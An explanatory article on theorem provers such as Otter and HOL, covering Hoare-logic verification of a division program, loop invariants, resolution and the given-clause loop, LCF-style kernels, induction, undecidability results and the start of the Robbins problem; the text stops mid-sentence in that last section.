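# Theorem provers such as HOL and Otter and the difficulty of verifying real software

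## What a theorem prover does and what it means to verify a program

A theorem prover is a computer program that finds or checks mathematical proofs. The statements to prove can come from pure mathematics, or they can be about another program or the circuits of a chip. Formal verification means proving that a program or chip meets its specification, which is a precise statement in logic of what it must do. *Theorem Proving for Verification* (Harrison, 2008) lists the three steps as modelling the system in logic, writing the specification, and proving that the model satisfies it.

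The usual alternative to proof is testing, in which a programmer runs the program on some inputs and, if the results look right, trusts it on the rest. A proof covers every input the specification allows, which may be infinitely many.

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof on its own once given a problem. In an interactive theorem prover, or proof assistant, a person guides the proof and the machine checks every step. The border is not sharp, and *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, describes a range from programs that only check detailed human proofs to powerful search programs that a person occasionally guides. Almost all the work of the 1950s and 1960s aimed at full automation. Serious interest in guided proof came somewhat later, which Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk attribute mainly to the fact that progress in automatic systems had levelled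 off. They expected guided proof to remain the only practical way to prove most non-trivial theorems about computer systems.

Seven provers recur in this field. Otter, which William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory in the late 1980s, is the only fully automated one. The others are interactive, though ACL2, developed in Texas around 1990, does a lot of searching on its own between the user's hints. Mike Gordon developed HOL, named after higher-order logic, at Cambridge in the second half of the 1980s. Its ancestor, Edinburgh LCF, dates from 1975. Isabelle began in 1986, also at Cambridge, and its most popular version, Isabelle/HOL, followed in 1991, according to its co-author Paulson (2025) in *50 years of proof assistants*. The French system Coq, now called Rocq, also dates from the 1980s, and PVS, from the Californian institute SRI, dates from the early 1990s. Lean, the newest,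 started at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Paulson credits the mathematician Kevin Buzzard with recruiting "a veritable army" of people to use it.

### A program that divides

One small program is enough to show what verification involves. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the method back to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, gave it its classic form in 1969, and used as his illustration a program that divides x by y by subtracting y over and over:

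```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The sign := means "becomes". At the end q should hold the quotient and r the remainder. With x = 17 and y = 5 the run goes like this:

| | r | q | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| after pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| after pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| after pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

Now r is smaller than 5, the loop stops, and the answer is 3 with remainder 2.

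Verifying the program first requires a specification, which has two parts. The precondition, x ≥ 0 and y > 0, describes the inputs for which the program has to work. The postcondition, x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, describes the result and is the school definition of division with remainder. The usual notation for the claim that the program meets its specification is {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition.

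Under the standard reading, which Gordon (2016) calls partial correctness in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, {P} C {Q} means that if C starts in a state where P holds and C finishes, then Q holds at the end. A program that runs forever satisfies this trivially. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program finishes.

A specification can also cover more or less of what the program does. Some tools look only for particular errors, such as a read outside the program's memory, and a clean result from such a tool doesn't show that the program correctly computes 17 divided by 5 as 3. A program is functionally correct if it does everything its full specification requires. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) explain in *Loop invariants* that the preferred way to prove this for programs of this kind is to annotate the program with logical statements, including one for every loop.

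### The invariant and the three conditions

The loop is the hard part because nobody knows in advance how often it will run. For 17 and 5 it runs three times, for 17 million and 5 it runs 3.4 million times, and the proof has to cover both. The way out is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop and carries the proof about it. The last column of the table gives it away. The values of r and q change, but q·y + r stays equal to x. The invariant for this program is

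x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0.

From the program, the specification and the invariant one can now derive the verification conditions. These are logical formulas with the property that, if all of them are true, the program is correct. The term goes back to Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. For a loop there are three, which King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, call initiation, preservation and exit:

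1. Initiation: if x ≥ 0 and y > 0, then x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0.
2. Preservation: if x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r ≥ y, then x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.
3. Exit: if x = q·y + r, r ≥ 0 and r < y, then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

The formulas come from a simple substitution rule. For a condition to hold of a variable after an assignment, it must hold of the expression on the right-hand side before the assignment. The invariant x = q·y + r must hold again after a pass through the loop. The last assignment in the pass is q := q + 1, so x = (q + 1)·y + r must hold just before it. The assignment before that is r := r − y, so x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) must hold before that one, and this is the conclusion of condition 2. Substituting 0 for q and x for r in the invariant gives the initiation condition.

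All three are easy to prove. In the first, 0·y + x is x. In the second, (q + 1)·y + (r − y) multiplies out to q·y + r, which equals x by assumption, and r − y cannot be negative because r ≥ y. The conclusion of the third just combines its assumptions. Together the three cover runs of any length, because the invariant is true on entry, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition when the loop stops.

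The three conditions are now statements about whole numbers, with no assignments or loops, so one can give them to a prover that has no built-in concept of a program. Hoare proved a slightly weaker property by hand. His proof takes twelve numbered lines, each justified by an axiom, a rule or a lemma, and he described it as "excessively tedious".

### Does it finish?

The proof so far does not rule out an endless loop. We can rule one out by finding a variant, a whole-number quantity that decreases on every pass and never drops below zero. Here r is a variant, because the invariant keeps it at zero or above and each pass lowers it by y. For 17 and 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and subtracting 5 again would make it negative. We must also prove that if y > 0, then r − y < r.

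The formula depends on y > 0, which holds inside the loop because no pass changes y. (A strict treatment adds y > 0 to the invariant.) Gordon shows that without this restriction, the condition for the variant is false at y = 0, where the program subtracts zero from 17 forever. Hoare's 1969 theorem has no precondition on y but is still true, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare acknowledged this, calling the property he had proved a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division*, a modern version of the same program for the verification tool Why3, requires a positive divisor and uses r as the variant.

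Proving termination is not always this easy. Gordon's counterexample is a two-line loop that halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when the number reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop stops for every starting number, and mathematicians had not settled it when he wrote.

### What a machine can do and what someone had to invent

Gordon splits the work on such a proof into three stages. First, somebody annotates the program with statements like the invariant, which he wrote "needs intelligence and a good understanding of how the program works". Another program then generates the verification conditions, a purely mechanical step. Finally, a prover tries to prove the conditions and returns any it could not prove to the human expert. Proving them is in general a problem for artificial intelligence, though he thought those for the division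 program were well within the reach of modern automatic provers. Floyd had foreseen much the same arrangement in 1967, in which the programmer would tag the entrances and one point in each innermost loop, and a verifying program would fill in the rest and attempt the proof.

Finding the invariant x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0 is a separate task, even though the invariant looks obvious once written down. Three other candidates fail for different reasons. The statement r ≥ 0 alone is true on entry and preserved by every pass, but it is too weak at the exit because it does not involve q. The statement r < y would be useful at the exit but is false on entry, where r is 17. The statement q ≤ x is true throughout every run that meets the precondition, but it fails the preservation test because q ≤ x alone does not imply q + 1 ≤ x. Such a statement has to be strengthened before it is useful in the proof,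 even though it is always true.

There are recipes for finding invariants. Furia and colleagues studied 21 algorithms and found that an invariant is typically a relaxed form of the postcondition. In division, one of their cases, removing r < y from the postcondition leaves the invariant, and the loop stops when r < y becomes true. For selection sort, which repeatedly picks the smallest remaining element of a list and puts it next in line, the recipe yields "the first i elements are in order". This is true but too weak, because the next element might belong further forward. The proof also needs the fact that no remaining element is smaller than any element already in place, which Furia and colleagues concede is harder to get by editing the postcondition.

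Finding loop invariants is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for all programs. King and Koutavas still count it among the central obstacles to automatic verification. They had two language models, small enough to run on a personal computer, supply the loop invariants for 472 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Before training for the task, both models got fewer than 10% of the programs through the verifier on the first attempt. After training, they got 50.8% and 53.6% through. The verifier rejects bad invariants, so a wrong guess wastes time but does not produce a false proof.

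### A specification that is too weak

The verifier has no such protection against a bad specification. Suppose that whoever wrote the postcondition for division left out "r is less than y". What remains is x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. The program above satisfies this, and so does a much shorter one:

```
r := x
q := 0
```

The program does no division. For 17 and 5 it returns quotient 0 and remainder 17. Its only verification condition is that x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ 0 and y > 0, which is identical to the earlier initiation condition. This condition is true, so any prover, however strong, will be right to accept it.

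An omission in a two-clause specification is easy to spot, but Gordon gives an example that takes two corrections to fix. A first attempt to specify a sorting program requires that the first N elements of the array end up in increasing order. A program that overwrites them all with zeros satisfies this, so the specification must also require the result to be a rearrangement of the original elements. The single command N := 1 still satisfies the specification, because a list of one element is always in order, so it must also require that N keep its value.

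The full specification of division also has this last defect. If the program may overwrite its inputs, then when asked to divide 17 by 5, it can set x to 0, y to 1, and both q and r to 0. Then x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y both hold, but q and r are not the quotient and remainder of 17 divided by 5. To fix this, the specification can refer to the original values of x and y or, as in Filliâtre's version, make them parameters that the program cannot change.

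### The step that no prover takes

Harrison presents formal verification as a chain of four items: the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof shows that the design model satisfies the formal specification. It does not show that the model matches the actual system or that the specification matches what people wanted.

The model of arithmetic used above allows whole numbers of any size, while a computer's integers have a largest value. Hoare allowed for this by choosing nine axioms that hold both for ordinary arithmetic and for the non-negative integers of a real machine. They hold whether the machine halts when a number grows too large, sticks at the maximum or wraps round to zero, so his proof covers all these cases. Binary search, a standard way of looking something up in a sorted list, needs the midpoint between positions i and j.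 Mathematically, (i + j)/2 rounded down is correct. On a computer, as Furia and colleagues point out, the sum can exceed the largest representable number even though i, j and the midpoint all fit, so a program should compute i + (j − i)/2 instead. Both versions can be proved correct if integers are assumed to be unlimited.

Hoare suggested proving the compiler and hardware correct as well as the program, after which confidence in the program's results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Each of these proofs needs its own model and specification.

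A program can satisfy its specification without doing what was wanted. Gordon's version of the division example has no precondition and requires only that x = q·y + r and r < y. He remarks that the program satisfies this even when x is negative. For x = −17 and y = 5, the loop never runs, and the verified result is quotient 0, remainder −17. Many programming languages would return −3 and −2, and others −4 and 3. All three pairs satisfy his postcondition. Which pair is right depends on what the division is for, and the person who writes the specification has to decide.

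## How Otter and HOL work, and what logic says they cannot do

Once someone has settled the specification and the invariants, the remaining work is to prove a list of formulas. Otter searches for proofs on its own, using first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there is" apply only to objects. HOL uses higher-order logic, in which these phrases can also apply to functions and properties, and a person chooses most of the steps in the proof.

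### Clauses and resolution

Otter proves theorems by contradiction. The user enters the axioms and the negation of the goal, and Otter draws consequences until it reaches a contradiction, which means the goal follows from the axioms.

Otter first turns every formula into clauses. A clause is a list of basic statements or their negations, joined by "or", in which the variables stand for any object. "If x and y are multiples of 7, so is x + y" becomes "x is not a multiple of 7, or y is not, or x + y is". Otter removes "there is" by inventing a name for the object, a step called Skolemization, so "some number is not a multiple of 7" becomes "c is not a multiple of 7".

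Here is a small problem in Otter's notation, where M means "is a multiple of 7", a minus sign means "not" and a vertical bar means "or". The goal is to show that if a and b are multiples of 7, then (a + b) + a is too.

```
set(binary_res).

list(usable).
M(a).
M(b).
-M(x) | -M(y) | M(x+y).
end_of_list.

list(sos).
-M((a+b)+a).
end_of_list.
```

The first line turns on resolution, an inference rule that J. A. Robinson published in 1965. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, removes the statement and its negation, and joins what is left. From "p or q" and "not p or r" it yields "q or r". The two statements can differ if some substitution for their variables makes them identical. For example, M(x+y) matches M((a+b)+a) if x is a+b and y is a. Resolving the third clause with the negated goal therefore leaves -M(a+b) | -M(a).

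### The given-clause loop

Otter keeps its clauses on two main lists. Clauses on `usable` can take part in inferences. Those on `sos`, short for "set of support", are waiting their turn. One pass through the main loop, as McCune (2003), in *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual*, sets it out, goes like this:

1. Otter picks the "best" clause on `sos`, by default the one with the fewest symbols. This is the given clause.
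2. Otter moves it to `usable`.
3. Otter draws every inference that combines the given clause with clauses on `usable`, simplifies the results, discards the useless ones and adds the rest to `sos`.

The loop ends when Otter finds a contradiction or `sos` is empty.

In the example, the negated goal is the only clause on `sos`, so Otter picks it and derives -M(a+b) | -M(a). Since M(a) is on `usable`, -M(a) cannot hold, and Otter immediately deletes it, leaving -M(a+b). On the next pass Otter resolves -M(a+b) with the rule about sums, gets -M(a) | -M(b), and deletes both alternatives. A clause with no alternatives left is a contradiction, so the proof is finished after two passes. In reverse, these steps are the proof a person would normally give: a + b is a multiple of 7, and adding a gives another one.

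McCune lists 21 steps for processing a new clause, 14 of them optional. Besides deleting impossible alternatives, Otter can rewrite the clause with known equations (demodulation) and drop it if a more general clause already covers it (subsumption). McCune explains that Otter sometimes fails to draw an obvious inference, even when it has all the clauses for it, because one of them is still waiting on `sos`. If waiting clauses could take part, Otter would draw the same inference twice, once for each parent.

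### How fast the list grows

The proof was short because only the negated goal started on `sos`. Suppose the user puts M(a) and M(b) there instead and moves the negated goal to `usable`. If Otter also uses hyperresolution, which removes all the "not" alternatives of a rule in one step, it works forward from the facts. The first round adds M(a+a), M(a+b), M(b+a) and M(b+b), which makes six facts. The next round adds the sums of all pairs of those six, and so on:

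| Rounds | Facts of the form M(...) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 1,446 |
| 4 | 2,090,918 |

Each number is the square of the one before, plus 2. The goal (a+b)+a appears among the 38 facts. A goal with two more additions, (((a+b)+a)+b)+a, appears only in the fourth round, among two million facts. When Otter works backwards from the negation of this longer goal, it needs four passes and keeps almost no clauses. The set of support strategy bans every inference whose parents are all unsupported input clauses, so Otter cannot derive new clauses from the axioms alone. But the user has to decide which clauses have support.

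A weight limit also restricts the search. By default, a clause's weight is its number of symbols, so M(a) weighs 2 and the longer goal weighs 10. Only 550 facts weigh 10 or less, so with the limit at 10 the forward search can't produce more than that. With the limit at 9, it produces 102 facts and Otter stops without a proof, because it discards the fact that would complete the proof before comparing it with the negated goal. In a real problem, nobody knows in advance how much the heaviest clause in the proof will weigh.

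Most of the 550 facts are the same few sums written in different ways. McCune's manual contains a pair of rewrite rules that sort the terms of such an operation into a fixed order. With these rules, sums differ only in how many a's and b's they contain, and the 550 facts shrink to 20. The goal must be in sorted form too. According to *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (McCune, 1996), Otter takes the laws that permit this sorting as axioms, whereas EQP, the prover McCune used to settle the Robbins problem in algebra, builds them into its matching step.

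If Otter always picks the lightest clause, it may never pick a heavy one that the proof requires. A setting called `pick_given_ratio` makes it take, say, five clauses by weight and then the oldest one. In a conference talk, Schulz, who wrote the competing prover E, summarized the folklore that taking clauses strictly in order of age is "obviously fair, but awful", preferring small ones is good, and mixing the two is better. He associated the belief that the best ratio is 5 with Otter.

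### Equations

For equations Otter has a separate rule, paramodulation. If one clause contains s = t and another contains a term that matches s, Otter may replace that term by t. McCune's manual includes an input file for groups, which are sets with an operation ·, a neutral element e and an inverse x′ for every x. It has three axioms (and the formality x = x):

e·x = x,  x′·x = e,  (x·y)·z = x·(y·z).

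In the axioms, the neutral element and the inverse appear only on the left. To prove that x·e = x holds as well, the user enters the negation, c·e ≠ c. A refutation by hand takes four steps:

1. In (x′·x)·z = x′·(x·z), replace x′·x by e and then e·z by z. The result is x′·(x·z) = z.
2. In this new equation, put x′ for x and x for z. This gives x″·(x′·x) = x, and hence x″·e = x.
3. Put x′ for x and x·z for z instead. This gives x″·(x′·(x·z)) = x·z. The inner part x′·(x·z) equals z by step 1, so x″·z = x·z.
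4. Taking e for z in step 3 gives x″·e = x·e. Since x″·e is x, it follows that x·e = x, which contradicts c·e ≠ c.

Nothing in the goal suggests using x″, the inverse of the inverse. A search that tries all small combinations will find it, but will also produce a great many equations that lead nowhere. The set of support also helps less here, because McCune's simplest strategy that is sure to find a paramodulation proof, if one exists, puts all the input clauses on `sos`.

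A harder example in the manual shows how much the user may have to add. The commutator of two group elements x and y is x′·y′·x·y, which measures how far they are from commuting. Levi's theorem is that if the commutator operation is associative, every commutator commutes with every element of the group. McCune's file sets the weight limit to 20 and the ratio to 5. It also lists seven templates for terms, and Otter discards any clause containing a term that matches one of them. McCune called the choice of templates "purely heuristic, derived from experimentation and intuition". With these settings, Otter finds the proof in about a minute.

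McCune admitted that restrictions like these can exclude every proof, but he almost always used a weight limit because it saved time and memory. Otter can also adjust the limit itself. When a third of the available memory is full, it resets the limit so that only the lightest 5% of the waiting clauses would pass. McCune found both figures by trial and error. Otter also has an autonomous mode, in which it picks its own settings, and McCune recommended this mode for a first attempt. One directory of *Otter 3.3 Examples*, a published collection of input files, consists of problems that are easy for Otter in this mode. McCune wrote that most work with Otter involves the user, who changes the settings and tries again after a failure, or supplies hints from the proof of a related theorem.

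Later provers automated part of this tuning. *Entrants' System Descriptions*, published by TPTP, a public library of test problems, covers the systems entered in a 2003 competition. It describes both E and Vampire as running variants of the given-clause loop. E chooses among about 50 strategies according to features of the problem, such as the number of clauses and whether they contain equations. Used alone, the worst strategy solved about 45% of the library and the best about 55%. All were general-purpose, so we can infer little from the narrow gap about settings made for one theorem, like McCune's seven templates.

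### A kernel that alone can make theorems

A complicated program running a long search can make errors. McCune wrote that Otter had a very good record but that, as far as he knew, nobody had verified any of its code. He advised checking any important proof by hand or with an independent program. One of his own tricks was to rename unwanted terms "junk" so that the weight limit would remove them. When the limit failed to remove a clause containing junk, Otter occasionally produced a false proof.

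HOL's design, which comes from Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, prevents a mistake of this kind from leading to a false theorem. HOL is written in ML, a programming language Milner developed for LCF, and has a special data type for theorems. A program can inspect, store or pass on a theorem, but only functions in the kernel can create one. ML's type checker enforces this restriction on all code outside the kernel, including anything the user adds.

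The kernel of Gordon's original HOL has eight primitive rules. A theorem in HOL has the form Γ ⊢ t, meaning that t follows from the assumptions Γ. Four of the rules are:

- Assume: for any formula t, make t ⊢ t.
- Reflexivity: for any term t, make ⊢ t = t.
- Discharge: from Γ ⊢ t, make Γ without s ⊢ s → t.
- Modus ponens: from Γ ⊢ s → t and Δ ⊢ s, make Γ, Δ ⊢ t.

The others handle substitution, functions and types. To prove p → p, one calls Assume on p to get p ⊢ p and then discharges p, which leaves ⊢ p → p. Every HOL theorem, however long its proof, results from calls like these, starting from a handful of axioms and the user's definitions. (A user can add a false axiom, and the kernel will accept it.)

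Proving anything substantial directly from the eight rules would be tedious, so users write ML functions that call the kernel many times. An error in such a function can make it fail or return a theorem other than the intended one, but never a false one. In *Interactive Theorem Proving in Industry*, Harrison (2012) says that one of the main attractions of LCF and its descendants is that people can extend the system by programming without making it less reliable. He also quotes Milner, who turned to interaction after writing an automatic prover in Swansea and being "shattered with the difficulty of doing anything interesting" with it.

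An outside program can search for a proof by any method, and HOL's kernel then only has to replay the result through its own rules. Harrison notes that checking a proof is often much faster than finding it, even in a slow prover. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool works this way with first-order provers. Translating a problem for these provers loses information, because most of them have neither Isabelle's types nor quantification over functions. Some also don't report their proofs in enough detail to replay.

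### Goals and tactics

The primitive rules run forwards, from known theorems to new ones, but people usually work backwards from what they want to prove. In HOL they do this with tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of simpler goals and a justification. The justification is a function that turns theorems for the simpler goals into a theorem for the original one. For the goal A ∧ B ("A and B"), the obvious tactic returns the two goals A and B. Its justification takes the theorems ⊢ A and ⊢ B and uses the inference rules to derive ⊢ A ∧ B.

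Once no goals remain, HOL runs the justifications in reverse order, and the kernel builds the theorem. A badly written tactic may turn a provable goal into an unprovable one or return too few goals. If it returns too few, the justification fails or produces a different theorem from the one the user asked for. Users can chain tactics together, try one if another fails, or repeat one until it no longer applies, and the result is also a tactic. John McCarthy predicted something like this in 1961, in a passage that Harrison and colleagues quote. He thought proofs for a computer might be shorter than ordinary ones, since the machine can do more work on each step than a human reader would.

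### A proof by induction

Take the formula 0 + 1 + ... + n = n(n+1)/2. For n = 4, both sides are 10. Logic has no "...", so the user first defines the sum S by two equations:

S(0) = 0,  S(n+1) = S(n) + (n+1).

It is convenient to get rid of the division and prove 2·S(n) = n·(n+1) for all n. Applied to this goal, the induction tactic returns two goals:

- Base case: 2·S(0) = 0·(0+1).
- Step: 2·S(n+1) = (n+1)·(n+2), on the assumption that 2·S(n) = n·(n+1).

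Rewriting with the definition turns the base case into 0 = 0. In the induction step, it turns the left side into 2·S(n) + 2·(n+1). By the induction hypothesis, this equals n·(n+1) + 2·(n+1), which is (n+1)·(n+2). Tactics for rewriting and arithmetic do all of this. The user doubled the formula, chose induction on n and named the definition for rewriting. Halving both sides gives the original formula.

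HOL has the principle of induction as a single theorem:

for every property P, if P(0) holds and P(n) implies P(n+1) for all n, then P(n) holds for all n.

The tactic takes 2·S(n) = n·(n+1) for P. This is where higher-order logic matters, because the statement begins with "for every property".

### Why Otter cannot find this proof

First-order logic has no way to write "for every property P". The usual substitute is an infinite family of axioms, one for each formula that could take the place of P. Otter's input is a finite list of clauses, so the user has to pick the axioms the proof needs. Once the user has chosen the induction axiom for 2·S(n) = n·(n+1), Otter has only some ordinary equational reasoning left to do.

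Without an induction axiom, Otter cannot prove the general formula for S, however long it runs. From the two equations for S and the usual laws of arithmetic, it can prove that S(4) = 10 and, in principle, any other single case. The general formula does not follow from these equations and laws, and Otter derives only what follows from its input. The equations and laws also hold in structures that contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, extra "numbers" that nobody can reach by starting at 0 and adding 1. On all these extra numbers, S can be 1 larger than the formula gives and still satisfy S(n+1) = S(n) + (n+1). McCune listed number theory among the areas where people expect to use a theorem prover but Otter is mostly unsuitable, though he mentioned that Art Quaife had used it to prove many interesting theorems there. He also wrote that Otter was not aimed at verifying hardware or software.

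Choosing P is not always as simple as copying the goal. A program would probably compute the sum with a running total s:

```
while n > 0:
    s := s + n
    n := n − 1
```

Let T(n, s) be the final total. Then T(0, s) = s and T(n+1, s) = T(n, s+n+1), and the claim is that 2·T(n, 0) = n·(n+1). Induction on this claim gets stuck. In the step we have to know T(n, n+1), while the assumption is about T(n, 0). The way out is to prove something more general:

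2·T(n, s) = n·(n+1) + 2·s for every s.

Now the assumption covers s = n+1, so the step can be proved. The term 2·s, which is not in the original claim, comes from thinking about what the loop does. When the loop starts from n = 4 and s = 0, the quantity n·(n+1) + 2·s stays at 20 on every pass, so the missing lemma is a loop invariant in another form.

Logic helps explain why such inventions are hard to automate. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that lemmas are never needed in pure first-order logic. Every provable statement has a proof made up of instances of its own parts, although that proof may be enormously longer than one that uses lemmas. This no longer holds when proofs can use induction, and a prover may then have to find a formula that appears nowhere in the problem.

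### Automating part of induction

McCune referred readers with inductive problems to the work of Robert Boyer, J Moore and Matt Kaufmann. Boyer and Moore's prover Nqthm and its successor ACL2 look for inductions automatically, using the recursion in the definitions. S(n+1) is defined in terms of S(n), so a goal about S suggests an induction in which the case for n is used to prove the case for n+1. A function that works through a binary tree suggests an induction over the two subtrees.

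A proof attempt begins with simplification. If any goals remain, the prover tries a fixed series of other steps, such as using an equation from the assumptions and then discarding it, or replacing a complicated term with a variable to get a more general goal. When these are exhausted, it sets up an induction and repeats the whole process on the new goals. The user doesn't intervene during a run. If the proof fails, the user reads the goals where the prover got stuck, works out which lemma would have helped, has the prover establish it, and tries the original theorem again.

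For the formula about S, this works with little or no help. For T, replacing 0 by a variable gives 2·T(n, s) = n·(n+1), which is false unless s = 0. The user usually has to supply the missing term, 2·s. ACL2's logic is also weaker than HOL's. It is first-order, with a built-in induction principle, and most ACL2 theorems have no explicit "for all" or "there is". This restriction is deliberate, because simpler statements are easier to rewrite automatically.

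### What no prover can do

Four theorems set limits on all of these systems, and any future ones.

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic is complete, meaning that any statement true in every structure that satisfies the axioms can be proved from them. A systematic search will therefore eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order formula is provable. First-order provability is therefore called semi-decidable, because a program can confirm every provable statement but no program can also recognise all the unprovable ones.

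In the multiples of 7 example, suppose the goal is M(c), where c is a new name that no axiom mentions. The forward search produces sums of a and b forever. The backward search stops at once because -M(c) matches nothing, which here shows that the goal is unprovable. So some unprovable goals can be recognised, but no method recognises them all. It follows that no computable formula can use the length of a statement to give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a program could recognise any unprovable statement by trying all proofs up to the limit and finding none that worked.

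Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it slightly in 1936. In Rosser's form, it applies to any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For every such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Either the statement or its negation is true, so there is a truth the system cannot prove. HOL, if consistent, is such a system. Adding the missing truth as an axiom creates a new system with a different unprovable truth.

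This also means that higher-order logic has no counterpart to the completeness theorem, at least if "for every property" means literally every property. Under that reading, induction rules out the strange extra numbers, so every truth of arithmetic follows from a few axioms. A complete set of rules would prove all these truths, which Gödel's theorem shows is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property. One example is "correctly divides x by y". The proof for this example relies on the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Given a program A and an input, we can write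 a new program that runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then divides x by y correctly. If A stops, the new program is a correct division program. If A runs for ever, the new program never answers. If an algorithm could recognise correct division programs, we could therefore use it to decide whether A stops.

### Why a particular program can still be proved correct

Church, Turing and Rice proved that no single method gives the right answer for every formula or every program. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct, as the previous section did for the division program with a few lines of algebra. Rice's theorem applies to the whole class of division programs, including the one that first runs A. It does not apply to a verifier that may answer "don't know" or ask for an invariant, or to one that accepts only programs in a restricted language.

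Gödel's theorem concerns single statements, and it implies that for any consistent prover like HOL there are correct programs that it cannot prove correct. One example is a program that takes a number n, checks the first n candidate proofs in HOL's own system, and returns 1 if one of them proves 0 = 1, and 0 otherwise. If HOL is consistent, the program always returns 0. But HOL cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stronger system can prove that the program always returns 0. Programs of this kind are rare outside logic, and the programs people want to verify generally work for reasons that their authors could explain.

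Stephen Cook showed in 1978 that, for simple programs with loops, Hoare's rules are complete relative to arithmetic. If such a program satisfies a specification {P} C {Q}, then there are invariants, expressible in arithmetic with addition and multiplication, for which all the verification conditions are true. Verification can therefore fail only if no person or program finds the invariants, or if one of the conditions lacks a proof.

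Strictly speaking, Turing's and Rice's theorems don't apply to real computers, because they assume unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, and in principle one could follow it through all of them. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The obstacle for real programs is the number of states, and a proof is a way to avoid going through them one by one.

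### The price of a decidable logic

Another way to avoid undecidability is to limit what formulas can express. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that linear integer arithmetic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula in it is true. Its formulas may contain whole numbers, variables, addition, comparison, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", but not multiplication of one variable by another.

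Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every decision algorithm for Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition, takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some formulas of length n, for all sufficiently large n. When cn is 5, that is about four billion steps. When cn is 7, the number of steps has 39 digits. Formulas that don't mix "for all" with "there is" are much faster to decide, and most verification conditions about simple loops are of this kind. Harrison and colleagues describe quantifier-free combinations of theories as especially valuable for verification. These combinations led to today's SMT solvers, which automatically decide formulas that mix propositional logic with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories.

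Linear arithmetic is easier over the real numbers than over the integers. Harrison cites Farkas's lemma: if a set of linear inequalities has no real solution, some combination of them is plainly false, such as 1 < 0. One verification condition for division was that r ≥ y implies r − y ≥ 0. Its negation consists of r − y ≥ 0 and r − y < 0, which together give 0 < 0. An outside program can search for the right combination, and HOL only has to add up the inequalities. Over the integers this is not always enough. The equation 2m = 2n + 1 has real solutions but no integer ones, and showing this requires noticing that one side is even and the other odd.

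The rest of the division example falls outside the decidable fragment because q·y multiplies two variables. With unrestricted multiplication, no algorithm can decide the truths of integer arithmetic, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that none can even decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has an integer solution. A solver can still handle the condition for division because, after multiplying out, q·y appears on both sides and can be treated as a single unknown.

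| Logic | A statement it can express | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | if p or q, and not p, then q | decide every statement, though all known methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Linear integer arithmetic | if r ≥ y, then r − y ≥ 0 | decide every statement, in at least doubly exponential time in the worst case |
| First-order logic | the group axioms imply x·e = x | find a proof of every valid statement, but not recognise every invalid one |
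| Higher-order logic | induction for every property P | find proofs of some valid statements, but no program finds them all |

Users of provers disagree about how much to automate. Harrison and colleagues write that the painstaking use of an interactive prover can look clumsy and impractical to people used to fast automatic tools. But a problem that an automatic method can barely solve may need very long running times and extensive tuning, and a person with an interactive prover might spend that effort better by splitting the problem into simpler ones.

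## Competitions and experiments: what automated provers could prove alone

Some long automatic searches do succeed. On 10 October 1996 EQP, a close relative of Otter that handles only equations, proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. The search took about eight days and answered a question from the 1930s that no mathematician had settled.

### The Robbins problem

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 E. V. Huntington published three equations from which all its laws follow. With x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x", McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, gives them as

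x + y = y + x,  (x + y) + z = x + (y + z),  n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

The first half of the third equation means "x and not y", the second half means "x and y", and one of the two is true exactly when x is. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could take its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

A Robbins algebra is any structure that satisfies this equation and Huntington's first two. Every Boolean algebra is a Robbins algebra. The open question was the converse, whether Huntington's third equation follows from Robbins's. Neither man found a proof. Alfred Tarski also worked on the problem and, according to Hurd's *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gave it to graduate students and visiting mathematicians.

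The problem is hard because the familiar law n(n(x)) = x is missing. With that law, the proof takes one line. Putting n(x) for x in the Robbins equation gives

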